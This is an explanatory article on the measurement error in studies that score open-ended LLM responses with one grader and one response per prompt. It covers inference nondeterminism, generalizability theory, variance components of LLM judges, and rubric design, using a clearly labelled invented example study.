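# Scoring open-ended LLM responses with one grader and one response per prompt

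## What a study with one grader and one response per prompt measures

Computers can check some answers from large language models (LLMs), such as the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question. Many other responses, such as advice to a patient or a summary of a contract, can be good or bad in several ways at once, so someone has to read and judge them. Researchers who compare models on these open-ended tasks often run a small study. They write a handful of questions, put each one to every model once, have a single person or model grade the responses, and report an average for each model. Medical journals publish many similar studies, often with two or more graders.

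The averages are easy to compute and hard to interpret, because most of what could have changed them happened only once.

### From prompt to average

A prompt is one question or task for a model, and a response is one text that the model generates for it. The model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so one early draw can change the rest of the response, and the same prompt can produce different responses.

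A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, runs of the same prompt often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 on the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is ranked first. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical, but people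 using a public chat window can't choose the server's software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and version of the processors. They are worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps where a small early difference can grow.

A grader scores each response against a rubric, the written rules for what earns each score. In the rubric from *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* (Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues, 2026), scores for answers to patients' questions about curvature of the spine run from 1, for an excellent response that needs no clarification, to 4, for an unsatisfactory one that needs a lot. The grader can be a person or a language model that receives the prompt, the response and the rubric and returns a number. The researcher then averages each model's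 scores over the prompts.

### An invented study

The following study and its numbers are made up. The study's author writes ten prompts and gives each one once to six models, labeled A to F in order of release. One grader then scores each of the sixty responses from 1 to 5.

| Model, in order of release | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten scores | 29 | 33 | 28 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
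| Average | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The author writes that newer models do better.

These averages contain no error as a description of the sixty marked responses. The grader gave Model A's responses 29 points. Traub and Rowley, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Understanding Reliability* (1991), make the same point about school tests: a score of 49 is an exact count of right answers but an uncertain measure of ability. The author's sentence is about the models, so it also covers prompts that nobody asked and responses that nobody sampled. The gaps between models also amount to only a few of the grader's points. Models A and C differ by one point on one response, Model E trails D by two points over ten prompts, and the newest model leads the oldest by eight. Six averages may also be too few to support a trend.

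### Reliability, validity and standard error

Reliability is how consistent the scores would be if someone repeated the measurement. Validity is how well the scores reflect the quality the researcher wants to measure.

Educational researchers developed the theory of reliability through work on pupils and exams. In the version Traub and Rowley teach, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. They warn that the name "true score" is misleading, because it means only the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. A pupil who is good at taking tests may score too high every time. The excess is bias, and it is included in the pupil's true score. Only the scatter around the true score counts as error, so a consistent bias doesn't affect reliability.

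A score can therefore be reliable and wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model, grade 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. It gave the same whole number all three times for 97.3% of the responses. Nine people also scored the responses and agreed closely with one another, but the model's scores averaged 23 points higher than theirs. The model also ordered the responses differently. Its scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the people's, on a scale where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. Tiwari uses "reliability" to mean agreement with people, but in the vocabulary of testing, the repeated scores show reliability and the disagreement with people is evidence about validity. LLaMA-3-8B is both old and small, so the same gap shouldn't be expected from a current grader.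 But repeated grading by the same model could not have revealed a gap of any size.

Variance measures the scatter of a set of scores as their average squared distance from the mean. The scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and the scores 1, 1, 5, 5 both average 3, but the first set has a variance of 0.5 and the second a variance of 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in rubric points, like the scores themselves. It is about 0.7 points for the first set and exactly 2 for the second.

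In Traub and Rowley's model, the variance of observed scores is the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total. An observed variance of 100 could be 90 plus 10, for a reliability of 0.9, or 40 plus 60, for a reliability of 0.4, and the scores from one sitting can't show which is right. Similarly, the differences among the sixty scores in the invented study combine several variance components, one for each source of variation, and many of these can't be estimated separately with a single score per response. Reliability also depends on who takes the test, so the same exam separates students of mixed ability better than students of similar ability. In the same way, prompts and a grader that easily distinguish a weak model from a strong one may fail to distinguish six models of nearly equal quality.

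The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. For an average of *n* independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of *n*. If one model's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of its average would be 1/√10, or about 0.32 points.

The "endless repetition" behind that formula could use the same questions each time or new ones like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the simple formula gives valid margins of error for the wider universe and needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. The invented study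 should be about the wider universe, since hardly anyone cares about ten particular prompts. Even then, 0.32 would leave out anything that stays the same in all ten scores, such as the one grader's habits.

### Four repetitions the study lacks

The averages, and the order of the models, may depend on which ten prompts the study used. Testing the models on ten other prompts of the same kind would show whether they do. School tests give an idea of how much scores can change with the questions. Traub and Rowley show the results of 199 pupils who took two thirty-question mathematics tests designed to be equally hard. One pupil scored 27 and then 16, another 5 and then 16, and the correlation between the two tests was 0.63. With only ten prompts, scores could change even more. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, which compares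 models on bone stress injuries, says in its limitations section that a different set of ten questions could have produced different comparative results.

With one response per prompt, researchers can't tell whether a model would earn the same score if they asked again. Scoring more responses to the same prompts would show how much each score depended on which response the model happened to give. The first response is as random as any later one, so keeping only that response hides the variability without removing it from the score. *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, a study of surgical advice, gets this wrong. It put 24 questions to five chatbots and kept only the first response to each, in order "to limit the probabilistic response variability". *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* correctly explains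 that, because five chatbots received 60 questions once each, the researchers had no measure of how much a chatbot varied from one response to the next.

Having the same grader score the same sixty texts again, without seeing the first scores, would show whether the grader is consistent. Researchers seldom do this. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls this consistency self-reliability and reports that data on it are "completely missing from human annotations in existing benchmarks". Language-model graders need the check too, because their scores are sampled text and can change between runs. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a language model scored each response once, at temperature 1.0, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say how often a second run would have changed a verdict. In an earlier pilot, two runs on 20 responses gave identical scores,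 which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

The remaining repetition is to have another grader use the same rubric, which shows how much the scores depend on the grader. Graders who agree with themselves can still disagree with each other. In *What Platform Scores Miss*, a study of AI teaching agents for medical students, three language models each graded 167 dialogues four times. All three came close to repeating their own scores, but Claude gave the top mark in 17% of its ratings, DeepSeek in 30% and Qwen in 51%. They agreed only broadly on which agents were better, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.71 between Claude and the other two. If Qwen had been the only grader, its consistency would have looked like a good sign, and nobody would have known that half its ratings were top marks because of who was grading.

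Human experts can disagree widely about the same responses. Vu-Han and colleagues had six spine surgeons rate the same twenty responses, and the intraclass correlation was 0.04. Roughly speaking, 4% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences among the responses, and the rest came from the surgeons and from chance. This may partly reflect things other than careless marking. The surgeons had no joint training session with the rubric, and the median ratings mostly lay between 2 and 3, so there was little difference among the responses to agree on. With one surgeon instead of six, the study would have produced the same kind of averages but couldn't have shown the disagreement.

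### Why researchers use the design anyway

Studies use one grader and one response per prompt mostly because repetition takes a lot of time. Suppose the invented study used three responses per prompt and two graders, who each scored every response twice. The sixty gradings would become 720. At five minutes each, the reading would take sixty hours instead of five, without adding any prompts. In a real study, *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, researchers put 26 questions on root canal treatment to five chatbots nine times each. This produced 1,170 responses instead of the 130 from a single round, and two experienced specialists scored every one.

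Specialists of that sort are scarce, and RAND, the American research organisation, names the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the main constraint on evaluating models at scale. This is a weaker excuse for grading only once when the grader is a language model, which can grade sixty responses a second time in minutes, though checking whether its scores match expert judgement still takes experts. Habit probably plays a part too. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* observes that evaluation pipelines often treat LLMs as deterministic functions, and running a deterministic function twice gives the same result.

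This design is sometimes enough for a study with a modest aim. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* used seven questions and asks readers to treat the findings as exploratory. Vu-Han and colleagues entered each of their ten questions once per model, to imitate a patient who asks only once. That is reasonable if the goal is to show surgeons an example of what a patient may bring to the clinic. It doesn't justify a claim about what patients typically read, because patients who ask the same question get different responses, and Vu-Han and colleagues accept this. They found no detectable difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 but don't call the two equivalent, citing the single responses, the ten questions, the disagreement among the surgeons and the surgeons' knowledge of which model had written what. They put the chance of detecting even a medium-sized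 difference below 40%.

The closest published match to the invented study is part of Yan (2026), *Workflow Topology–Guided Skill Loading for Agentic AI in Clinical Trial Data Pipelines*. Yan tested six conditions, each a different way of giving a model background rules for preparing clinical trial data, on ten tasks. A statistical programmer with ten years of experience scored one output for each combination of task and condition, sixty in all, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which condition was which. Yan lists "one rater and one seeded output per cell" as the main limitation of these scores, and accordingly uses them only as a partial check on an automated grader, with which the programmer agreed moderately. To compare the six conditions, Yan uses the automated grader's scores for three outputs per combination, 180 in all.

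## The sources of variation in a single score

Traub and Rowley's model has one error term for everything that could have changed a score. That is too coarse for planning a study of language models, because different kinds of repetition reduce different parts of the error. Ten more prompts would reduce the error from an unlucky choice of prompts but not the error from a strict grader, and a second grader would do the opposite. Researchers have to split the error by source to see which repetition would help.

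### One score written as a sum

Suppose that in the invented study, Model C's response to the fourth prompt earned a 2. That score is the sum of an overall level and eight effects:

score = overall level + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + response + severity + grader-by-model + grader-by-response + re-grade noise

The overall level is the average over all the models, prompts, responses and graders that the study might have used. The model effect is how far Model C's average lies above or below that level, and it is the only effect the author wants to know. The prompt effect is positive for an easy prompt and negative for a hard one. The model-by-prompt effect appears when Model C is unusually good or bad at this particular prompt, as when a model answers tax law questions well but most others poorly. The response effect is how much better or worse this text is than what Model C typically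 writes for the same prompt.

The other four effects come from the grader. Severity is the grader's constant tendency to score high or low. The grader-by-model effect is a tendency to favor or mark down Model C's responses, perhaps because of their style. The grader-by-response effect is the grader's disagreement with other graders about this one text, for example when the grader forgives an omission that most would penalize. Re-grade noise is the part of the score that would change if the same grader scored the same text again.

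With terms in the same order as the equation, the score of 2 might be the sum 3.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1. Model C is slightly better than average in this example, but the prompt was hard, the response was weak and the grader was strict. The grader records only the total, and nobody can observe the separate terms.

The equation simplifies in two ways. First, it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, considers this usually defensible for scales with five or more roughly evenly spaced categories. Second, the equation has no separate term for a grader's strictness on a particular prompt, regardless of which model answers it, and includes that strictness in the grader-by-response effect.

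If the effects are independent, their variances add. The invented study has these components, which are made up like the rest of it:

| Source | Variance component | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.40 | More prompts |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.20 | More prompts |
| Response | 0.25 | More responses, to the same prompts or to new ones |
| Severity | 0.15 | More graders |
| Grader-by-model | 0.05 | More graders |
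| Grader-by-response | 0.15 | More graders or more responses |
| Re-grade noise | 0.10 | Any additional grading |

The variances in the table add up to 1.30, so a single score is typically about 1.1 points away from the model's average. The table leaves out the variance among models because the scores are meant to measure those differences.

### Generalizability theory

The equation comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s onward for educational and psychological tests. They started from the fact that anyone who uses a test score would have accepted a score from other questions, other graders or another day just as readily. They called the set of all acceptable observations the universe, and a person's average score over that set the universe score. Reliability is then how accurately one can generalize from a few observations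 to the universe.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method through an imaginary investigator who wants to measure how well people write. She first runs a G study (G for generalizability), in which several raters score essays that the same people wrote on the same prompts. From these scores she estimates each component of the variance. The variance among people, which is her signal, is 0.25. Differences in prompt difficulty add 0.06, and differences in rater severity add 0.02. Another 0.15 arises because different people do better on different prompts, and 0.04 because raters disagree slightly about who writes best. The remaining 0.12 covers everything else.

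The D study (D for decision) comes next and needs no new data. The investigator picks a possible design and divides each component by the number of prompts, raters or combinations of the two over which that design would average. For three prompts and two raters, the components other than the signal then add up to 0.12, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.35. She can repeat the calculation for any other design. In Brennan's example, extra prompts reduce the error faster than extra raters do, and there is little point in having more than three raters.

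In a study of language models, the model takes the place of the person. With *p* prompts, *r* responses to each prompt, and *g* graders who each score every response *k* times, the error variance of one model's average is:

(prompt + model-by-prompt) / *p* + response / *pr* + (severity + grader-by-model) / *g* + grader-by-response / *prg* + re-grade noise / *prgk*

The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws of it in the average. An average over ten prompts contains ten different prompt effects, which partly cancel. If one grader scored everything, that average contains the same severity effect ten times, so a severity effect of −0.4 shifts the average by −0.4 however many prompts there are.

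### The visible error and the full error

The usual formula calculates the standard error of Model A's mean score from the variance among its ten scores. Five of the seven components contribute to this variance: prompt, model-by-prompt, response, grader-by-response and re-grade noise. They add up to 1.10. Dividing by ten gives 0.11, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.33.

The grader's severity and the grader-by-model effect are the same in all ten scores, so they don't add to the spread. They still shift the average, and averaging ten scores from one grader doesn't reduce the variance they contribute. The full error variance is 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.31, which gives a standard error of 0.56.

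A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, should contain the true value in 95% of studies. If the errors are roughly normal, an interval based on the visible standard error of 0.33 would contain it in only about 76%. With a hundred prompts, the visible standard error would fall by about two thirds, to 0.10, but the full one would fall only slightly, to 0.46, so the interval would contain the true value in about 35% of studies.

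Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error with one grader would be 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.44 with two graders and the original ten prompts.

These figures describe the error in a model's average score, which matters for a claim such as "Model F averages 3.7". Brennan calls this absolute error and distinguishes it from relative error, which affects comparisons among those who took the same test. In the writing example with three prompts and two raters, the relative standard error is 0.30, compared with an absolute standard error of 0.35, because a hard prompt or a strict rater lowers everyone's score equally. A lenient grader also raises all six models' scores equally, so their order doesn't change. The grader-by-model effect doesn't cancel out in comparisons because, by definition, it differs from one model to the next.

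### What the sixty scores can separate

Researchers estimate variance components by comparing averages. If two graders score the same responses, the gap between their overall averages reflects their difference in severity, and changes in that gap from model to model reflect the grader-by-model effect. Every average also contains some noise from smaller-scale effects, so researchers estimate that noise and subtract it.

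This works only for effects that the study repeated. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that with one trial per model and question, no statistic can separate a model's weakness on that question from bad luck. The invented study has the same problem with several effects. The grader's severity is mixed into the overall level, and the grader-by-model effects are mixed into the differences between models. The prompt component can be estimated from the differences between prompts. The remaining four components, which total 0.70, form a single remainder.

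The six models' average scores range from 2.8 to 3.7 and have a variance of 0.11. Over ten prompts, the remainder alone would produce a variance of 0.07. That leaves 0.04 for real differences between the models and the grader's leanings toward particular models combined. The leanings have a variance component of 0.05, so they could account for all of it. An estimate from six models is very rough, and the real differences may well be larger, but we can't tell from the sixty scores how much of the 0.04 comes from them.

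The author would therefore have to estimate the other components in a pilot study with repeated responses and a second grader, or take them from published work. Using published values is risky because the components vary a great deal between settings. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter examined practical tests in mathematics, science and military jobs, where trained raters judged performance consistently. The choice of tasks was the major source of error, and a dependable score required many tasks. In the scoliosis study, the six surgeons had no joint training with the rubric and agreed very little. Based on the first study, an author would add prompts, but based on the second, they would add graders or train the ones they had.

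Researchers have also begun to estimate variance components for language models as graders. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two human raters and seven language models score 120 texts by thirty learners of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so human scores may not be more reliable than those of current models.

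### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to the whole process of turning a model's output into a number, in a framework called total evaluation error. Like Brennan's investigator, the framework's user first estimates the components and then uses them to predict the error of other designs.

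The equation models one stage of the process at a time. At the grading stage, an "item" is a prompt and a model's response to it, and a "judge" is a language model that grades. The score depends on the item, the wording of the grading instructions, the judge and the judge's temperature. The equation also includes interaction terms for most pairs of these factors, and a residual for the variation between runs of the same judge on identical input. In the invented study's terms, the residual is re-grade noise, and the item-by-judge interaction is close to the grader-by-response effect.

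For *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* runs at a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is:

item / *N* + wording / *V* + item-by-wording / *NV* + item-by-judge / *NM* + wording-by-judge / *VM* + residual / *NVMR*

plus two terms for interactions with temperature.

Messing tested this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, by giving 36 of its prompts to each of four models. Dropping three refusals left 141 responses. Three judges classified each response as safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgments cost about $12.

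The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the largest share, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges agreed on most responses and disagreed on a few borderline ones. These disagreements average out as a study adds items, but a judge's overall leaning does not.

The usual "naive" standard errors ignore these other sources of variation. They were 43% too small in the safety test and 57% too small in a test on multiple-choice questions. (In the invented study, 0.33 is 40% below 0.56.) Messing also reports that when judges rated political ideology on a numerical scale, naive 95% intervals contained the target value 49% of the time and corrected ones 93%.

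Messing plots the standard error of 360 possible designs for the safety test against their price. The starting point is 141 items with one wording, one judge and one run. Using three wordings and three judges costs nine times as much and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight runs, costs 120 times as much as the starting point but cuts the standard error by only a further 3%. Repeated runs average out only the residual, and the 141 items have already averaged out most of that. Using fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

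The multiple-choice test used MMLU, a benchmark with known answers, so Messing could check the estimates against true accuracy. Messing compared three designs with the same budget in 1,000 simulated repetitions. The first asked each question three times in the same wording, the second asked each question once, and the third followed the projections. The third design had roughly half the error of the standard single-wording approach. Its intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for the other two.

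This is good evidence that planning from variance components can help, but the specific advice doesn't carry over to a ten-prompt study. The projections favored spending on more questions first, because differences among questions made up 43.4% of the variance and wording only 0.5%. New wordings became worthwhile once all 200 available questions were in use. The invented study still has many more questions it could add. Multiple-choice answers also need no judge, so the test doesn't measure judge severity.

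### Assumptions behind the framework

The framework treats judges as fixed effects, meaning that it takes the chosen judges as given instead of as a sample from a larger group. Messing argues that researchers choose judges deliberately and that there is no meaningful population to draw them from. The formula above therefore has no term for the judge alone divided by *M*. The standard error doesn't include a judge's severity, which is something to report separately by showing how the result changes with another judge.

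The standard error of 0.56 in the invented study is based on treating the grader as one of many who could have done the job. If the author had treated the grader as fixed, 0.33 would have been the right standard error for a narrower claim about how this grader would score Model A on other prompts. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, and that the investigator has to choose one to fit the intended use of the scores. Most authors who hire a single expert don't want to make a claim about that expert's taste, so for them the grader should count as a source of error.

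Three judges are also a very small sample for estimating how much judges differ. In a follow-up check, the item-by-judge share was 23.8% for the original three, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The last result suggests that the disagreement wasn't just due to one weak judge, and that the share depends heavily on which models are on the panel.

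The analysis also assumes additivity, meaning that effects add up and anything more complicated than an interaction between two factors goes into the residual. The projections held up fairly well in simulations that violated this and other assumptions, with biases of at most 9%. The percentages are less robust. About 94% of the safety verdicts were "safe", and a statistical model designed for such lopsided yes-or-no data raised the item-by-judge share from 44% to 87%. Researchers can use the ranking of the components as a guide, but they shouldn't copy the percentages into another study.

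The framework also has no term for a judge that favors one model's responses, because it analyzes models and judges in separate stages. This is a serious omission for anyone comparing models. The grader-by-model component is the smallest in the invented study, but it adds 0.05 to the error variance of every average. That is almost half of what the five visible components add together when scores are averaged over ten prompts.

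Adding judges doesn't correct an error that all of them make. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found such an error when sixteen language models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed more with one another than with expert observers. The choice of model and instructions accounted for only 15% of the mismatch between the ratings and how much the pupils went on to learn, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Combining the models, either by unanimous vote or by giving more weight to those with better benchmark scores, made the mismatch worse.

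## Writing the rubric and marking as the only human grader

An author who can't pay for a second grader can't average out a single grader's severity or taste. But the author can write a rubric that leaves less to judgment during marking, and arrange the marking so that the remaining errors affect all the models alike. The evidence on marking comes mostly from school and university essays. The recent evidence on rubrics comes mostly from language-model graders, and only part of it applies to human graders.

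### How far graders differ without firm rules

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examined how educated readers differ when nobody controls how they grade. Fifty-three people, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variability in grades was random or came from individual readers' own preferences. Most of the systematic differences in standards came from five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good. A lone grader without a rubric may belong to any of these schools, and people who read the resulting study can't tell which.

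Markers can disagree widely even in a subject with right and wrong answers. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same two English papers to 200 teachers, and the marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. They expected mathematics teachers to agree better. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that the marks for a mathematics paper varied even more, possibly because some teachers penalized untidiness and others ignored it.

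A century later, Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the experiment with teachers from one American school district. They had spent at least two days learning to grade by seven shared traits, such as ideas, organization and word choice. Seventy-three of them scored the same essay out of 100, and their scores ranged from 50 to 96. Ten gave it an A and six failed it.

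A rubric has to specify how ratings convert to points and which faults to penalize, because a list of good qualities leaves both undecided. The teachers used the same trait names, but each had to write their own point scheme. One gave the essay's ideas 5 out of 6 and converted this to 12 out of 14, or about 86%. The same teacher converted a 4, which the training materials called "effective", to 9 out of 14, or 64%, a failing grade in that district. Teachers also disagreed about whether to penalize an essay for stating its thesis late or for addressing the reader as "you".

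### One overall score, several traits or a list

A rubric can use one overall score, a separate score for each of several traits, or a yes or no for each criterion in a list.

An overall score suits qualities that are hard to break into parts, such as whether advice would help the person who asked, but the grader has to weigh strengths against faults anew for every response. Trait scores show where a model fails, but traits scored in one reading aren't measured independently. A grader who likes a response may mark it up on every trait, and averaging the scores doesn't remove that error. A list of criteria replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. However, whoever writes the list has to know in advance what a good response contains, and a response can meet every criterion and still be confusing.

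*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared five ways to have a language model apply a rubric. The simplest put the whole rubric into one request. Another went through a list of required items one at a time. A third, criteria decomposition, had a model break the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. A fourth had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and the fifth used software to adjust the instructions. The researchers measured the average difference between each method's scores and those of human experts, as a share of the scale.

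The single request usually had the lowest error. On 235 school essays, its error was between 12% and 14% across five models, and decomposition raised it to between 14% and 18%. On a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests, decomposition roughly doubled or tripled the error for most models. The rewritten rubrics did even worse on that test, with errors of at least 44%, compared with at most 15% for the original.

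Checking list items one at a time had mixed results. On biology questions, each with its own list of up to 22 required items, this method gave an error of 14% to 16% with every model. Checking the whole list in one request gave an error of 12% to 26%, depending on the model. The weaker models did better with one item at a time, and the strongest did slightly better with the whole list. On a set of computer-based biology tasks, checking one item at a time was worse for all five models.

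These results are a reason to be wary of elaborate rubrics, but they don't show that lists of criteria are bad. A model wrote the decomposed criteria, and the researchers set the weights using artificial examples. The experts had given the essays overall scores, which favors a method that does the same. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each method ran only once, so the test measured how close the scores were to the experts' scores but not how repeatable they were.

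With ten prompts and one human grader, a list of criteria makes sense for prompts where the author can write down the required content before seeing any responses. For other prompts, an overall score with a written description of each level is better, because a list would only approximate what the author cares about.

### Scale points, anchors and ceilings

A longer scale is less precise than it looks. Brimi's 73 teachers graded on a 100-point scale but used only thirty different scores. Many of these were round numbers or the lowest or highest score within a letter grade. Eight teachers gave a 75, the lowest C, and six gave an 84, the highest C.

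A scale with fewer points adds more rounding error. If quality varies smoothly and the grader rounds it to points a distance *w* apart, rounding adds a variance of about *w*²/12. On the invented study's 1 to 5 scale, that is 0.08, a small part of the total variance of 1.30. Allowing half points would reduce it to 0.02. Using only three levels, at 1, 3 and 5, would raise it to 0.33, more than any variance component except the prompts. Five levels are therefore about enough, unless the grader can tell more apart.

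Anchors are written descriptions of what earns each score, ideally with a sample response for each. If one of the ten prompts asks how to treat a minor burn at home, a 5 might mean that every step is correct and the response says when to see a doctor. A 3 might mean that the advice is safe but leaves out an important step, and a 1 might mean that following the advice would make the injury worse. The rubric also needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a thorough response with one harmful step. Without a rule, the grader may give that response a 4 in the morning and a 2 in the afternoon.

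A ceiling effect occurs when many responses earn the top score, so their scores don't show differences in quality. It also makes the results look more certain than they are. If a model earns ten 5s, its scores have no spread, and the usual formula gives its average a standard error of zero. The averages in the invented study lie between 2.8 and 3.7, so the effect is probably small there, but it might matter if a stronger seventh model were added.

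Harder prompts or stricter criteria can raise the ceiling. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents partly on refactoring, which means reorganizing a program without changing what it does. With automated tests as the only check, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. Experts also wrote criteria about whether the new code was easy to maintain and whether the agent had removed the old pieces. The models' scores on these criteria were much lower and further apart. A rubric author can check for a ceiling in advance by trying the rubric on a few responses from the oldest and newest models to prompts outside the final ten.

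Averaging treats scores as equally spaced, which can also hide a serious fault. If a 1 means dangerous advice and a 5 is only a more polished 4, a model that scores 1 and 5 is worse than one that scores 3 and 3, though both average 3. Counting how many criteria on a list a response meets has the same problem, because a trivial criterion counts as much as a vital one. The author can publish how often each model earned each score, and can check whether the models rank in the same order if the scores are spaced differently or if the ranking uses the number of responses that score 4 or more.

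### Wording and repeatability

If a grader could reasonably answer either yes or no to a criterion, the score depends partly on luck. AI benchmark developers measure this by having a language model apply the same criteria to the same responses several times.

For *SWE Atlas*, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software projects five times each. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of the 510 judgments. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this agreement to criteria that are self-contained and atomic, meaning that each checks one thing. Three experts had also reviewed every task, and the team had dropped any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous. The team didn't test the dropped criteria, so it's unclear how much the review helped.

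A score that combines many criteria can be less stable than any one of them. *SWE Atlas* passes an answer only if it meets every mandatory criterion. If each criterion has a 0.8% chance of being unstable, an answer with ten criteria has about an 8% chance of having at least one unstable criterion. If the answer meets the other nine, that criterion alone can change whether the answer passes. If the score were the share of criteria met, the same change would move it by only 10 percentage points.

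*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for judging software repairs. GPT-5 applied 100 criteria from each model five times, and its five gradings disagreed on 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. GPT-5 graded both sets, so a difference between graders can't explain the gap. But the samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

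In the same paper, a model that couldn't look at the code wrote a vague criterion about changing the file "that contains HTML generation logic". With access to the code, the model named the exact class and file, so the grader no longer had to decide what counts as generation logic.

Specific wording can also make a criterion wrong in a way that leads every grader to mark down a good response. Programmers' fixes for the same faults passed all the tests but earned only 82% of the available points on average under Sonnet's criteria, partly because some criteria were too strict about where in the code to make the change. When a model's repair passed the tests but scored poorly on the criteria, GPT-5 classed 46% of the failed criteria as redundant, over-specified or otherwise of little use.

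Even experts find good criteria hard to write. Shaik, Picanço Lima Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, had experts write thousands of criteria for questions about business documents. The experts reliably produced correct answers but had to revise their criteria before a grader could apply them one at a time. The researchers name six recurring faults, illustrated below with examples made up for the prompt about burns.

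| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | "Says to use cool water" and "Says to cool the burn with water" | One piece of advice earns two points |
| Compound | "Says to cool the burn and not to use ice" | The grader has to guess what to do with a response that says only one |
| Ambiguous | "Says to cool the burn for long enough" | Five minutes may pass on one day and fail on another |
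| Overly broad | "Gives good first-aid advice" | The grader has to make the whole judgment in one step |
| Structural | "Ends with a list of warning signs" | A response that gives the signs earlier loses a point |
| Prompt-restating | "Says that the burn is minor" | A response earns a point for repeating the question |

The benchmark's criteria also define how close an answer must be to pass. One requires a profit figure of $420 million but accepts anything from $400 million to $440 million. The ambiguous criterion in the table could similarly become "Says to cool the burn under running water for at least ten minutes".

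A human grader's repeated gradings will probably agree less than 99.2% of the time. A language model that grades each response in a new request doesn't get tired or remember the previous one. When its gradings disagree, the cause is usually random sampling combined with a criterion that it could apply either way. A person faces the same ambiguities and also has good and bad days. A high rate of agreement is also easier to reach with two options than with five.

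Studies of examiners suggest that clear criteria help people too, but not always. Murphy (1982) compared original marks with re-marks in British school examinations. The correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00 for the mathematics papers, but between 0.73 and 0.85 in an earlier study of English papers for eighteen-year-olds. Meadows and Billington note that the most reliable examinations tended to have highly structured questions, while the least reliable depended on essays. The subjects differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to structure. Wolf and Silver (1986) found that assessors of business and engineering trainees set very different standards for competence even though the written criteria seemed highly prescriptive.

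### Marking the sixty responses

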